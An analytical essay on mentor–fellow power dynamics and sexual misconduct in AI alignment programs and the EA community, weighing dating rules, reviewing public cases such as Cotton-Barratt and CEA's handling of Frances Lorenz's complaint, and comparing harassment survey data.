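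Most critics of stricter norms accepted the argument where one person has formal power over the other, but objected to extending it to the whole community. A company's rules cover one part of an employee's life, but many people in EA have all their close friends there, so a rule for the community would also cover their private lives. One participant therefore wanted organisations to set rules for their own staff and leave the community to behave as a group of friends. Another warning was that people fall in love regardless of norms, so rules that are too strict produce shame and lying. A hidden relationship is worse for everyone else than an open one, because people who are hiding a relationship don't recuse themselves from decisions over it.

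The undergraduate quoted above made a different objection. She would feel insulted if a higher-status man liked her but would not date her because he thought a woman in her position could not be honest with him. She defended relationships between people of different standing as long as their professional dealings created no conflict of interest. Other women in the discussion then described depending on senior colleagues for references and future work. She came to think that norms designed for those women would probably do more good than harm, because the movement would otherwise lose women. She still worried about what people were leaving unsaid.

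A rule that allows dating where there is "no professional tie" has a weakness in alignment research, because a professional tie can form after the relationship starts. A fellow who starts seeing a researcher at another organisation in July may apply for a job on his team in October. The researcher can then step out of the hiring decision, which protects the other applicants and interferes much less with the couple's private lives than forbidding the relationship in July would have.

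A narrower disagreement remains about newcomers. One participant argued that seniority mattered more than formal hierarchy, and that established members who date people new to the community were the bigger worry. If so, a program should consider every mentor and staff member who socialises with its fellows, as well as each fellow's supervisor.

### One case under three rules

In a hypothetical case, seven weeks into a twelve-week program, a mentor is attracted to a fellow he supervises. She likes working with him and hopes he will endorse her extension in week ten. He does not know whether the attraction is mutual.

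If the program has no rule about dating, a mentor decides for himself whether to ask his mentee out. If she says no, he may take it well, but she could not have known that beforehand, and for the next three weeks she will wonder how the refusal will affect her. If his endorsement is lukewarm, she will not be able to tell whether the cause was her research or her refusal, and he may not be sure himself. If she says yes, they may be very happy, but the other fellows in the group will have the doubts about authorship described above.

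Under a rule of disclosure with recusal, the mentor tells the program when the relationship begins, and someone else takes over the fellow's supervision and the decision on her endorsement. This works well for large funders, which can usually transfer a grant to another grantmaker. It works less well for a funder with only one grantmaker in an area, and a specialised research stream has much the same problem. Recusal there protects everyone else's interests but partly harms the fellow's, because she would start again with a new mentor in week eight and lose an ordinary reference from the person who had seen most of her work.

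Rules that require mentors to disclose relationships also miss the invitation that comes before one. If a mentor asks his mentee out and she declines, he has no relationship to disclose and goes on supervising her. The program could require him to report his attraction before he acts on it, but few people would tell an organisation about feelings that may come to nothing.

A ban on relationships during the program and for a period afterwards would prohibit a mentor from making a romantic invitation to his fellow. If he obeys, she never has to refuse an unwanted invitation. But if she is interested, they have to wait, possibly for a long time. With a twelve-month extension and six months afterwards, the ban would last about 21 months from the day she arrived. Some couples would hide the relationship rather than wait. If it then went badly, the fellow would have a reason not to report the mentor,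 because she had also broken the rule.

A program can reduce that risk by placing the duty on the mentor alone. The fellow would break no rule by dating him, and if she came forward, the program would move her to another mentor and she would keep her place, housing and stipend. The ban should continue after the mentorship for at least the months when she is most likely to need his reference. An employer may still call him years later, so after the ban ends he should tell anyone who asks for a reference that they have been a couple.

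For a mentor and a fellow he supervises, the ban seems the best of the three. The mentor has to wait some months, but only a ban spares the fellow from having to refuse him. Many universities have similar rules for professors and their own students. The case for a ban is weaker when the professional tie is weaker. Disclosure is probably enough for a mentor in another stream who has no say over the fellow, and two researchers who only attend the same conferences need no rule until one of them has to make a decision about the other.

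### Landlords, therapists and coaches

Some of the same problems arise without romance. If a mentor holds the lease on the house where a fellow lives, an argument about authorship may also put her room at risk. Small favours can be awkward too. During the 2023 debate, one participant imagined an employee who had to spend a weekend loading a manager's belongings into a truck in return for pizza and beer. Another replied that this problem was imaginary, while sexual pressure was a real problem in the community. Public complaints about EA seem to concern sexual pressure more often than housework, but psychological coaching between colleagues has caused a serious dispute.

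At Leverage Research, an organisation with close links to the EA and rationalist communities, people could be one another's colleagues, housemates and subjects of psychological experiments. Leverage worked on a wide range of projects from 2011 and became best known for trying to make people more capable by studying how they think. In the early years its members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. The original organisation broke up in 2019. It is only a comparison here, because it was not an alignment program and its members were not fellows.

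In 2021, former members of Leverage Research and people close to the group began to discuss it publicly. The LessWrong post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* set out facts that its author considered well known around the organisation but that nobody had collected in public. The author denied wanting to discredit the people involved. That October, *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* introduced LessWrong readers to a former member's account of the psychological harm she attributed to her time there.

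Another former member remembered Leverage as the best intellectual environment of their life, with kind and thoughtful colleagues who respected their boundaries. The worst part for them was hostility from the EA and rationalist communities, including hate mail. They added that Leverage was large and decentralised, and that they knew of at least two former employees who had seriously bad experiences. These accounts are compatible, because mistreatment often falls on a few people while most of their colleagues see nothing wrong. The good experiences of some former members therefore don't show that nobody suffered.

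In its response, Leverage Research asked anyone harmed by psychological experimentation to get in touch, because it wanted to understand the dangers before releasing its psychology research. The request covered its own techniques, called charting and Belief Reporting, as well as meditation and other methods popular in the same circles. Leverage acknowledged that it had not concentrated on standard professional norms between 2011 and 2019. It had an employee handbook that covered harassment and complaints, but no policy on dating, and it still had none in 2021. It also confirmed that its executive director had been in three long-term relationships with women who were employed by or affiliated with it, and described all three as consensual.

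A handbook that covers harassment may not address someone who is both a colleague and a kind of therapist. Licensed therapists learn a great deal about their clients and reveal little about themselves. To make this safe, the profession restricts sexual and business relationships with clients, and a board hears complaints. A mentor who uses similar techniques to help a fellow with her self-doubt learns the same sort of things about her without any of those restrictions, and an employer may later ask him how well she works on her own.

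Mentoring a friend, housemate or partner can go wrong even if the mentor never misuses what he knows about the mentee. She may hold back because she remembers that he will assess her, and so get little from the sessions, or she may forget, speak freely and regret it when she needs a reference.

In a related LessWrong discussion, an academic from outside the community suggested that the junior person should not be able to waive this protection. Under that rule, a mentor whose fellow asks him for intense psychological work should refuse for as long as he is responsible for her. This is sensible for structured techniques that probe someone's fears or beliefs, but it should not stop a mentor from asking a fellow who looks exhausted whether she is sleeping. A program that wants fellows to have more help than that can pay for a therapist or coach who has no part in the research and reports nothing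 to the mentor or to the staff who decide on extensions.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several news stories made the social life of the Bay Area's AI industry more widely known. They were about different groups of people, and few of the details involved alignment programs.

Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House After Repeated Pressure* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, published in September, of group houses popular with AI founders and engineers. The newspaper used police reports, court records and interviews with more than 20 people in the industry. It identified at least ten such houses and found that some had been the site of sexual harassment cases and rape allegations. Police had logged 37 incidents since 2022 at AGI House, a mansion in Hillsborough. At least 17 related to complaints about large parties and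 events, so the total is a poor measure of how common sexual misconduct was.

Two individual reports were more serious. A woman told Hillsborough police that a male resident had kept pressing her for sex after she refused, and that she had climbed over a gate to get away. Another woman had reported to police in December 2021 that a former member of a different house had raped her. That case was still under investigation. Both are allegations in police files, not court findings.

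These were startup houses. Some residents of the Hillsborough mansion paid up to $10,000 a month, more than a MATS stipend would cover. But Tech Times UK described the houses as places where technology workers made professional contacts. A resident who moves out to avoid someone may lose those contacts, and so may a fellow who leaves a much cheaper house full of alignment researchers.

In October, a heated argument broke out on social media over SlutCon, a conference that coaches men in flirting and sex, while it was meeting for the second time in Berkeley. The venue also hosts AI safety programs. Air Mail's *Welcome to SlutCon* (2026), by a reporter who attended, reported around 100 paying men, most of whom worked in tech or engineering. Their tickets cost between $2,100 and $20,000. Roughly 90 women took part as volunteers or for a few hundred dollars. The men had to pass an online quiz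 on the rules, which forbade them to touch the women without asking or to request their contact details.

Air Mail did not report any misconduct by a mentor, or that any fellow had felt obliged to attend. Sharing a building is weak evidence that a program approves of everything else that happens there. If anything, the conference had clearer rules about touching than a typical house party. A fellow might still feel uneasy about returning to rooms she had seen in the news for a research workshop. A program that rents the venue could at least keep its own events separate and tell fellows that nobody expects them at the others.

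The most direct claim about careers came in November, when the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published *'Horrifying': Meet the Anthropic Researcher Behind Silicon Valley's 'Consensual Non-Consent' Orgies* (Sibarium, 2026). Sibarium described private sex parties at which guests role-play resistance under rules that include a safe word. He reported that the parties attracted a disproportionate number of Anthropic and OpenAI employees, and that some women in AI felt pressured to attend to advance their careers. A business filing listed an Anthropic security researcher as a manager of the company behind the events. The researcher did not respond to a request for comment, and Anthropic declined to discuss individual employees.

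Sibarium also reported that at least one woman said she was sexually assaulted at one of the parties. Tech Times UK's *Women in AI Say They Felt Pressured To Attend 'Consensual Non-Consent' Parties* (2026) pointed out that nothing in his article connected the Anthropic researcher to that allegation, and that a filing does not prove that someone organised or hosted an event. It also noted that Sibarium's article gave no detailed first-hand account of who applied the pressure, and did not establish that the companies expected attendance or that any woman suffered professionally for staying away.

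Joseph had made the claim of pressure before the article appeared, writing in 2024 that such parties gave aspiring female researchers an incentive to sexualise themselves to reach the centre of the industry. She said that newcomers, immigrants and young people were also at a disadvantage when work and private life mixed. She did not object to the practice between people who trusted each other, and she preferred to criticise the culture rather than name anyone. Her post is one person's account of a scene she knew, and it gives no example of a job or introduction that depended on attending.

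Two days after the Free Beacon's article, Elizabeth Nolan Brown replied in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it had presented gossip as a #MeToo story. She saw no evidence that anyone at the companies, including their leaders, had pressured female employees to attend the parties, or that people even discussed them openly at the offices. One of the few pieces of evidence offered was a self-employed AI researcher's remark that he thought more highly of AI safety experts if he learned that they attended.

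Nolan Brown is right about the employers, since no published evidence shows that an AI company pressured anyone. But a mentee can feel pressure even when no employer applies it. If a senior researcher says publicly that going to certain parties raises his opinion of people, a newcomer who hopes for his recommendation has a reason to go, even though he has not invited her. This is only one man's remark, and he was describing his opinions, not a hiring decision. It is unknown whether many people who assess newcomers share his view.

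It can also be unclear when a private party becomes an organisation's responsibility. In an EA Forum discussion of group houses, one participant compared two invented employees. The first assaults someone at a house where his company has never recruited. The second works for a company that encourages informal recruiting, and he assaults the person he has been trying to recruit. In the participant's view, the first company has no special duty to investigate, but the second should investigate because it stood to benefit from the employee's recruiting conversations.

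In a program, the result of this test would depend on what the mentor did. If a fellow hears about a party from a housemate, going to it is part of her private life. The party becomes part of her fellowship if her mentor invites the whole stream in its chat channel, or if he chooses at the party who will join his next project. A program can tell mentors not to invite their fellows to sexual events, and can require them to decide projects and authorship in meetings that every fellow in the stream can attend.

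## Which cases have become public around alignment research?

None of the best-documented cases around alignment research involves a mentor and a fellow in a program such as MATS or SPAR, and no case inside an AI company's safety team is widely known. The case closest to mentoring concerns a senior man in EA whose work included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs. The others involve colleagues at a charity, housemates, couples, or employees who lived with their employers, most of them in the EA or rationalist communities.

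The lack of a public case from a fellowship is weak evidence that fellowships are safe. Programs do not seem to publish the outcomes of complaints, and few people outside a program will ask why a fellow left after six weeks. The public cases are better evidence of how organisations close to the field respond when someone complains. In two of them, outside investigators reached conclusions that are at least partly public. The rest are mostly allegations, some supported by witnesses or documents, and several of the people accused have denied them.

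### Owen Cotton-Barratt

Cotton-Barratt joined the board of Effective Ventures UK in 2020. Effective Ventures (EV) was a pair of linked charities, one British and one American, that hosted CEA and several other EA projects. By early 2023 he was also helping to organise a summit on existential security, the effort to prevent catastrophes that could wipe out humanity.

In February 2023, TIME published a woman's account of an influential figure in EA, naming neither of them. He had arranged for her to fly to the UK for a job interview, and she was surprised to learn she would be staying at his home instead of a hotel. She recalled that he made an explicit sexual remark about himself when she arrived. Later that month, EV UK's remaining trustees identified him as Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had resigned from the board on 11 February. According to Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, in *EV UK board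 statement on Owen's resignation*, the visit had taken place more than five years earlier. Cotton-Barratt's account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but he believed he had made significant mistakes, and he regretted his behaviour in some other cases.

The woman had told Julia Wise of the Community Health team about the visit in 2021, and they discussed what the woman wanted done. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues about reducing the risk of further problems, including one colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Cotton-Barratt apologised, and the woman told Wise that she felt relieved. Wise's 2022 essay on power dynamics drew partly on this case.

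Wise also learned, sometimes from Cotton-Barratt himself, of his other questionable encounters with women in EA. None seemed as serious on its own, and one of the women said she had accepted his apology and things were fine. A few months before the article appeared, he told Wise that he had made another woman uncomfortable. Wise did not contact her. Wise later wrote that the encounters formed a pattern and that she should have taken it more seriously.

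EV's two boards commissioned an investigation, led by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, into Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the Community Health team's response. The investigators interviewed him, Wise, her manager and several women, and read messages from the time. EV published the boards' unanimous conclusions on 29 January 2024.

The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had on multiple occasions expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. Several women said his advances had upset them, both because of how often he made them and because of what he said. Some could not easily avoid him, and one was staying at his house. He had recused himself in at least one professional matter but did not consistently acknowledge other possible conflicts of interest. Some incidents happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. In at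 least one case, he kept trying to contact a woman after being asked to stop. The boards concluded that he had caused substantial harm and should have foreseen at least some of it.

Cotton-Barratt accepted most of this. He called the overall impression broadly accurate, wrote that his actions had been wrong and harmful, and agreed that it was fair to expect him to have known better. He attributed his actions to handling romantic attraction badly and failing to notice what other people were experiencing. He questioned one finding, about repeated contact, and told the boards that it had confused him when he read a draft. He gave his view of each finding in a separate document.

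The boards banned him from EV's activities for two years, counting from his resignation, so almost half the ban had passed when they announced it. CEA had already told him to stay away from its events. The ban covered jobs, contracts, volunteering, events, retreats and membership of EV's shared offices. He could still post on the EA Forum, and he could enter an office for a meeting if a member invited him. He had to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning, and the boards could veto any grant to him from an EV project. After the ban ended, he would still need the boards' permission to attend overnight events.

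These restrictions applied only to EV's own projects, which were about to become independent organisations. The boards gave this as one reason for publishing their conclusions. Each new organisation would have to set its own policy without seeing the full report.

Only the boards and their legal teams read that report, and the people interviewed for it had no chance to respond to it directly. The boards left out much of the evidence to protect the women's anonymity, and advised readers to draw weaker conclusions than they would if they had the details. The investigators also approached women whom Wise already knew about, so they may have missed others. But because Cotton-Barratt accepted the main findings, the central facts are better established here than in most of the cases below.

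People on the EA Forum still disagreed about his character. One person who had worked with him wrote that he had misread other people's feelings and was not the manipulative type who never learns. Another replied that a man who charmed his male peers and harassed women would make the same impression on those peers. A third thought that the testimony of someone who knew him deserved some weight. The argument was mostly about how likely he was to do it again. A peer's testimony is of limited use in judging that, because a peer would have seen little of how he treated women with less influence.

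### The friend who handled the complaint

The boards also concluded that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. Wise and Cotton-Barratt were friends. They lived in different countries and were not close, but their families had spent time together. Wise told the woman this in 2021, and the two went ahead because neither could think of a better option. The woman felt it was unhealthy for EA that people with power were so entangled. A commenter on the 2023 statement pointed out that Cotton-Barratt also sat on the board of the charity that hosted CEA, Wise's employer.

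The boards had no clear evidence that Wise favoured him. They objected that CEA had no procedure for passing the case to someone else, no rule about when to inform the boards, and few checks on her decisions. Her manager knew only some of the facts. The colleague she consulted at the Future of Humanity Institute was then also an EV trustee, but she approached him as a member of the institute's staff. The full boards learned of the case only after the TIME article.

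A forum user asked Wise whether anyone would have investigated if TIME had published nothing. She said she hoped she would eventually have seen that there was more to do, but that she might not have.

The boards considered suspending or dismissing members of the team but decided that neither the intent nor the effect of the mistakes justified it. They ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a case, subject to approval by EV's lawyers. Wise apologised. She wished she had asked the women for permission to consult a colleague or hand the case over, and had told Cotton-Barratt more clearly what to change. The team has since taken on more caseworkers, who check one another's judgement on important cases.

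Wise did what the woman who complained had asked, and she was satisfied at first. The process still failed, because nobody was responsible for protecting women the accused man had yet to meet.

### Frances Lorenz and CEA

About ten months after EV published its conclusions, CEA's leaders received a document that they should have treated as harassment. Frances Lorenz worked on the CEA team that runs EA Global, the movement's main conferences. The man who wrote the document was on another team, shared no projects with her and had no authority over her. He had asked her out twice. She has not named him.

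Lorenz described what happened in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026), which she posted on 27 February under her forum name. In November 2024 the colleague sent a long document to the human resources department (HR), the chief executive, his own manager and two other colleagues. It contained a sexualised description of a rape that Lorenz had suffered outside work, speculation about her mental health, and comments on her private life. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees eventually had access to it.

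Lorenz found out because one recipient told her informally and begged her not to tell HR. She went to the Community Health team, which arranged for her and the colleague to work in separate rooms. As she understands it, the team tried to do more until CEA told it to stay out of an HR matter. For the next nine months, nobody from HR or management contacted her about the document.

Lorenz made a formal complaint in August 2025. CEA's legal staff conducted the interviews, and an outside lawyer decided in October that the document met the definition of harassment. She had asked to read the document first, but CEA had not let her. CEA then issued a no-contact order but let both of them keep using the same office and attending the same events, including the conferences she organised. It raised the idea of assigning them walking routes and meal times. She resigned and then appealed to the board.

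The board appointed a second investigator, who concluded that the document was sexual harassment under the UK's Equality Act 2010 and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

The colleague does not seem to have given a public account. CEA's legal staff told Lorenz that the colleague had been trying to decide whether to stay at CEA, and that the document was about more than her. She wrote that he had refused to apologise.

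After the appeal, CEA began a process that led to his resignation. It also hired an experienced HR manager and adopted a new policy on professional and personal interactions. Lorenz gave up any legal claims in return for compensation, and CEA paid for a lawyer to advise her. She had told the board she would not sign anything that stopped her from speaking publicly, and CEA left out the confidentiality clause her lawyer had expected.

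Neither investigator's report is public, so outsiders know the findings mainly from Lorenz's summary and quotations. CEA has not disputed them. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, was one of the people who had received the document. He apologised to her on the forum and acknowledged that CEA had made serious mistakes.

Robinson also said that the document had come to HR as a complaint about a colleague's behaviour, which an employer has to keep confidential and evaluate seriously, without retaliating against the person who made it. By his account, staff concentrated on the complaint and failed to investigate what its author had written about Lorenz. He said that CEA should have started an investigation without waiting for her, and that legal restrictions limited what he could disclose.

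Lorenz did not accept the explanation. She argued that a document sent to people outside HR from the start was not a confidential complaint, and that CEA could have looked into its author's concerns and his conduct towards her separately. She also objected to the suggestion that CEA had merely left it to her to act first, because she would never have known the document existed if everyone had followed CEA's procedures.

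### Did CEA's leaders know?

One forum commenter accused Lorenz of leading readers to believe that CEA's leaders had knowingly enabled sexual harassment. The commenter found it implausible that HR, the legal staff, the chief executive and several managers had all failed a basic moral test, and thought the document had more likely read as a messy workplace complaint with too much personal detail.

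Lorenz replied that she did not believe the leaders had acted knowingly. The second investigator had seen no evidence that any manager recognised the harassment and ignored it, and she attributed it to negligence and ignorance. CEA had argued that its staff were unusually open with their managers, but the investigator did not regard this as an excuse. The investigator found it hard to understand why, even in such a culture, no manager had seen that the information was too personal and sensitive to be there.

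The facts are therefore less disputed than the discussion might suggest. Several people read the document, and none treated it as harassment. CEA's policy already required managers to act on suspected harassment or risk discipline, and CEA had revised its anti-harassment policy after an earlier case. Lorenz concluded that policies were not the main problem. A manager who does not recognise a document as harassment will not follow even a good policy.

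It is less clear why CEA did so much more after the appeal than before it. Lorenz knew of two changes. She had said she would write publicly, and a senior man in the community had contacted Robinson about the case. The second investigation had also produced a more serious finding, which presumably increased CEA's legal risk. Robinson has not said which of these mattered, and Lorenz says she cannot know.

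She now works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In *Discrimination in AI safety* (2026), Lorenz and two others, one of whom had left CEA over its handling of the case, ask people in the field to report incidents confidentially.

### The TIME and Bloomberg reports

Cotton-Barratt was one of several men in TIME's February 2023 article, which drew on interviews with more than 30 people. Seven women connected to EA alleged misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Most of the incidents they described were in the Bay Area. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a small number of people and organisations in EA controlled the best jobs. TIME checked their accounts against documents from the period and spoke to people they had confided in.

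Wise told the magazine that she had received about 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She doubted that the movement itself was responsible, since some of the people accused had only a slight connection to it and sexual misconduct happens throughout society. The women replied that EA's high-minded goals and the overlap between its members' work, housing and relationships made misconduct easier to excuse.

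The article's most detailed case took place in a shared house in San Francisco, where about a third of the residents were in EA. A woman met the house's male co-leader at an EA conference, later dated him, and then accused him of sexual misconduct. His female co-leader, who said he had once got into her bed without her consent, told the other residents and recommended that he step down. Both women said the residents then turned on the co-leader who had spoken up. The man denied both allegations. He said his former girlfriend had never accused him of anything during their four years together and first did so months after a messy breakup. He also said his co-leader was using the claims to control the house.

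Nobody with any authority investigated, unless the police did. Both women filed police reports, but the San Francisco police would not describe any steps they had taken. The residents discussed the matter in a shared document, where one asked how to live with someone who might have done something horrible. Another estimated that between 1% and 10% of people had committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and calculated a chance of between 27% and 96% that they were living with such a person. The figures fit a household of about 31 people:

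1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 0.27 and 1 − 0.90³¹ ≈ 0.96.

This is the chance that at least one of 31 randomly chosen people has committed an assault. The residents needed to know how likely it was that this man had done so, given that two women had accused him, and the calculation leaves out both accusations.

They also brought in a mediator. Both women recalled the mediator stressing the possible damage to the man's career, and his former girlfriend felt that the mediator was urging her not to go to the police. The mediator told TIME that her words had been misrepresented and that she believed the women. She said she often advised against involving the police because it could be unhelpful and retraumatise people. She recommended that both leaders step down, but only the man did.

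Bloomberg published its own investigation in March 2023, and *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a post on the EA Forum, quoted it at length. Eight women in rationalist, EA and AI safety circles described harassment and abuse, and five alleged sexual assault or other sexual misconduct. At least three of the women Bloomberg named had also spoken to TIME, so the accounts in the two reports come from fewer than fifteen women.

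One of the women told Bloomberg that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. She said that after she confronted him, she lost job offers, speaking engagements and invitations to AI events, and others told her that such allegations held back AI safety. If her account is right, she faced the kind of retaliation that a mentee might fear from a mentor. But the article named neither her nor the researcher, so outsiders cannot check whether she lost the offers for another reason.

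Bloomberg also described how the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, handled accusations against Brent Dill, who had volunteered and worked for it. In 2018 two people accused him of abusing them during relationships they had with him when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. A CFAR committee that had investigated earlier claims circulated a summary that largely cleared him and called him an ally aligned with CFAR's goals. After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned Dill from its events. He did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

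Forum readers argued over how much to conclude from all this. Some pointed out that several of the incidents were years old, that they concerned rationalists more than EA, and that Bloomberg had left out what had already happened to some of the men. One participant argued that journalists find only a fraction of cases, because many victims tell nobody or do not want to relive what happened. A woman replied that her experience of EA had been no worse than of other communities, that she was tired of people discounting such reports, and that any large group will contain enough bad cases to fill an alarming article. Both arguments are sound, so nobody can estimate from the two articles how common misconduct was.

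### Sonia Joseph

Sonia Joseph, the AI researcher whose 2024 essay on San Francisco parties came up earlier, let TIME and Bloomberg use her name. In 2018, when she was 22, still at college and starting a career in AI research, she had dinner with a man nearly twice her age. TIME described him as prominent in the field and connected to EA. Bloomberg, in an account that appears to be of the same evening, reported that people had encouraged her to meet him because of his connections.

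Joseph said that the man argued for sexual relationships between adults and girls as a way to pass on knowledge, and she felt that he was grooming her. She told Bloomberg that he then followed her home, insisted on staying the night and slept on her living-room floor, and that she felt unsafe until he left in the morning.

Joseph's roommate confirmed to TIME that Joseph had told her about the incident. This supports Joseph's account, but the roommate could not vouch for what the man had said at dinner. A second woman, who had dated him several years earlier, separately alleged sexual misconduct. TIME did not name him, and neither publication appears to have printed a reply from him or mentioned any investigation.

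Joseph was in much the same position as a mentee, although the man was not her mentor. She was new to the field and had a professional reason to meet him, and no program or employer had arranged the meeting or could have handled a complaint about it. She has since moved away from EA, partly because of how it treats women.

### Nonlinear

The dispute over Nonlinear, a small organisation that has supported AI safety projects, was about how it treated its employees. Some lived and travelled with the founders, who therefore had influence over their housing and social lives as well as their jobs.

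Complaints about the behaviour of Nonlinear's founders were already circulating in late 2022. A participant in the forum discussion of the Bloomberg article objected that one founder had denied the complaints, and that the organisation was still hiring people from EA and controlled hundreds of thousands of dollars in funding. Someone replied that several people were looking into the matter, but that no governing body could force Nonlinear to do anything.

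In September 2023 Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, published a long post based largely on the accounts of two former Nonlinear employees who said they had been mistreated. Pace had gathered the information on his own initiative. Nonlinear replied that December with an even longer post, presenting its own evidence and calling many of the claims false or misleading.

No independent investigator appears to have ruled on the dispute. Readers had to compare two very long posts by people who had already reached opposite conclusions about events that few outsiders had seen. Friends and former colleagues defended the founders, but one forum user later pointed out that these supporters had not lived with the founders as their subordinates.

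### How the cases compare

Publicity came before decisive action in several of these cases. EV's full boards learned about Cotton-Barratt because of a magazine article, CFAR reversed its position after an outcry, and Lorenz's colleague left CEA after Lorenz said she would publish. But outsiders rarely hear about complaints that organisations settle promptly and well, so the public cases probably make organisations look worse than they usually are. Abandoned complaints are also missing, and their absence would make organisations look better than they are.

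The people who handled the complaints often had some tie to the accused. Wise was Cotton-Barratt's friend, CFAR's committee valued Dill's work for the community, and the San Francisco residents were judging a housemate. In another dispute that TIME reported, the mediator was romantically involved with the accused man, though she said she had not considered it an official mediation. At CEA, several leaders had received the document themselves, so a full investigation would have had to examine their own conduct. CEA told Lorenz it had not investigated the managers because it wanted to finish quickly for her benefit, but nobody had asked her whether she wanted that.

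The accused also had different kinds of power. Cotton-Barratt could help or harm a woman's career, and Nonlinear's founders had influence over both the jobs and the homes of their employees. Lorenz's colleague had no authority over her, but he sent his document to people who approved her salary and job title. She was harmed by a peer and then by her superiors' failure to act. A fellow could be harmed in the same way if their program ignored a complaint about another fellow.

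The difference that would matter most to a mentee is whether anyone had the authority to act. As an employee, Lorenz could make a formal complaint, appeal to a board and rely on employment law, but her case still took more than a year. Joseph and the women in the San Francisco house could go to the police or to their friends. A fellow is somewhere in between. Her program can stop working with a mentor, much as EV banned Cotton-Barratt from its own activities, but it cannot discipline him in his job. His employer can, but the fellow does not work there, and the employer may never learn of her complaint unless she or the program reports it.

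## How common is mistreatment by research supervisors?

Public cases can't show how common mistreatment is, so researchers have to survey mentees in general, including those with no complaints. They have run many such surveys in universities and other workplaces, but apparently none in an alignment program. The reported rates range from about 5% to about 70%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers asked and who chose to answer.

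### Acts or labels

Surveys that list specific acts produce higher figures than surveys with a direct question about sexual harassment, because most women who experience harassing behaviour at work do not call it that. *Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States* (Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues, 2003) pooled 55 randomly selected samples with more than 86,000 respondents in total. On average, 58% of women reported potentially harassing behaviour and 24% reported sexual harassment.

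A survey that asks about a list of specific behaviors may count a single clumsy joke that a woman soon forgot. If a survey instead asks directly whether she was mistreated, she has to decide what counts, and her answer depends partly on her age, her country and what her colleagues treat as normal. Percentages from two surveys may therefore not be comparable if the questions were worded differently.

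Ilies and colleagues also found signs that harassment is more common in organisations with large power differences between levels. This fits the worry about mentoring, but they compared workplaces, so it does not follow that the most powerful mentor in a program is the most likely to harass someone.

For universities, the National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018) brought together earlier research and commissioned interviews with forty women on science, engineering and medical faculties. The interviews were meant to show how harassment happens and how it affects careers, and forty people are too few to estimate a rate. The American Geosciences Institute's summary of the report (2018) cited a University of Texas survey in which about 20% of female science students and 27% of female engineering students had experienced sexual harassment from faculty or staff. These figures exclude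 harassment by other students, which makes them more relevant to mistreatment by supervisors, but "faculty or staff" still includes many people with no say over the student's career.

### Who answers

The best-known survey of research trainees, *Survey of Academic Field Experiences (SAFE)* (Clancy, Nelson and colleagues, 2014), relied on volunteers. In early 2013, the researchers surveyed scientists who had worked at field sites such as archaeological digs. They shared the link through email, social media and blogs, and readers passed it on. Of the 666 respondents, 58% were students or postdoctoral researchers.

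The questions mostly described behaviour, so respondents did not have to decide what to call it. Of those asked, 64% said they had personally experienced inappropriate or sexual remarks at a field site, including comments about beauty or about mental differences between the sexes. On a separate question, 22% said they had experienced physical sexual harassment or sexual contact without consent. Both questions covered a whole career.

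Clancy and colleagues also found that someone senior in the research team was responsible for about half of the women's experiences of mistreatment, while men more often described mistreatment by peers. Most of the women had been trainees at the time. Field sites resemble residential fellowships in that people live and work together away from home, sometimes under an organisation other than their own university.

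As Clancy and colleagues said, the 64% is not an estimate of how many field scientists have experienced harassment. People knew the subject before they took part, so some may have joined because they had experiences to report. But several colleagues told the researchers that they would not take part because revisiting their experiences was too traumatic. Several respondents may also have described the same site. Women made up 78% of the sample and reported harassment more often than men (70% versus 40%). With equal numbers of women and men, the overall figure would have been about 56%.

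The error could run in either direction, but an overestimate seems more likely, because Ilies and colleagues found substantially higher rates in convenience samples than in probability samples. *Enabling Fieldwork for All (EFFA) Framework*, a 2026 review, omits this caution and gives the result as 64% "of scientists". The survey's count is more reliable than the percentage. In a sample drawn from 32 disciplines, 423 people described such remarks, which is too many to blame on a few bad sites.

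### Bullying

A survey that asks only about sexual harassment will miss much of the mistreatment of students by supervisors. Willness (2007) cites a study in which only 1% to 3% of women had experienced sexual harassment by itself, while 22% had experienced it together with general incivility or mistreatment. Other people are bullied without being sexually harassed.

Several recent surveys of researchers cover both. Wellcome, a British research funder, surveyed researchers at all career stages for *What researchers think about the culture they work in* (2020). Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK research staff ‘bullied in past two years’* reported on a 2023 survey by Vitae, which supports researchers' careers. Nature (2025) surveyed doctoral students around the world, and Powell's *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (2025) gave separate results for those in the United States. Voxweb's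 *Almost half of female PhD candidates experience unwanted behaviour* (2026) reported the newest figures, which come from the Dutch national statistics office.

| Source | Who answered | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | More than 4,000 researchers, in the UK and elsewhere | No limit stated | 43% had experienced bullying or harassment, 61% had witnessed it |
| Times Higher Education | UK research staff | Past two years | About 20% had experienced bullying or harassment |
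| Nature | 3,785 doctoral students in 107 countries | Degree so far | 43% had experienced discrimination or harassment of some kind |
| Powell | The 568 of those students who were in the US | Degree so far | 51% any kind, 17% bullying or general harassment, 5% sexual harassment |
| Voxweb | Recent Dutch PhD graduates | Whole PhD | 44% of women and 26% of men had experienced unwanted behaviour, and one in ten women sexual harassment |

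The time window probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows, since a person has many more chances to meet a bully in a fifteen-year career than in two years. The samples also differ, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to the time window.

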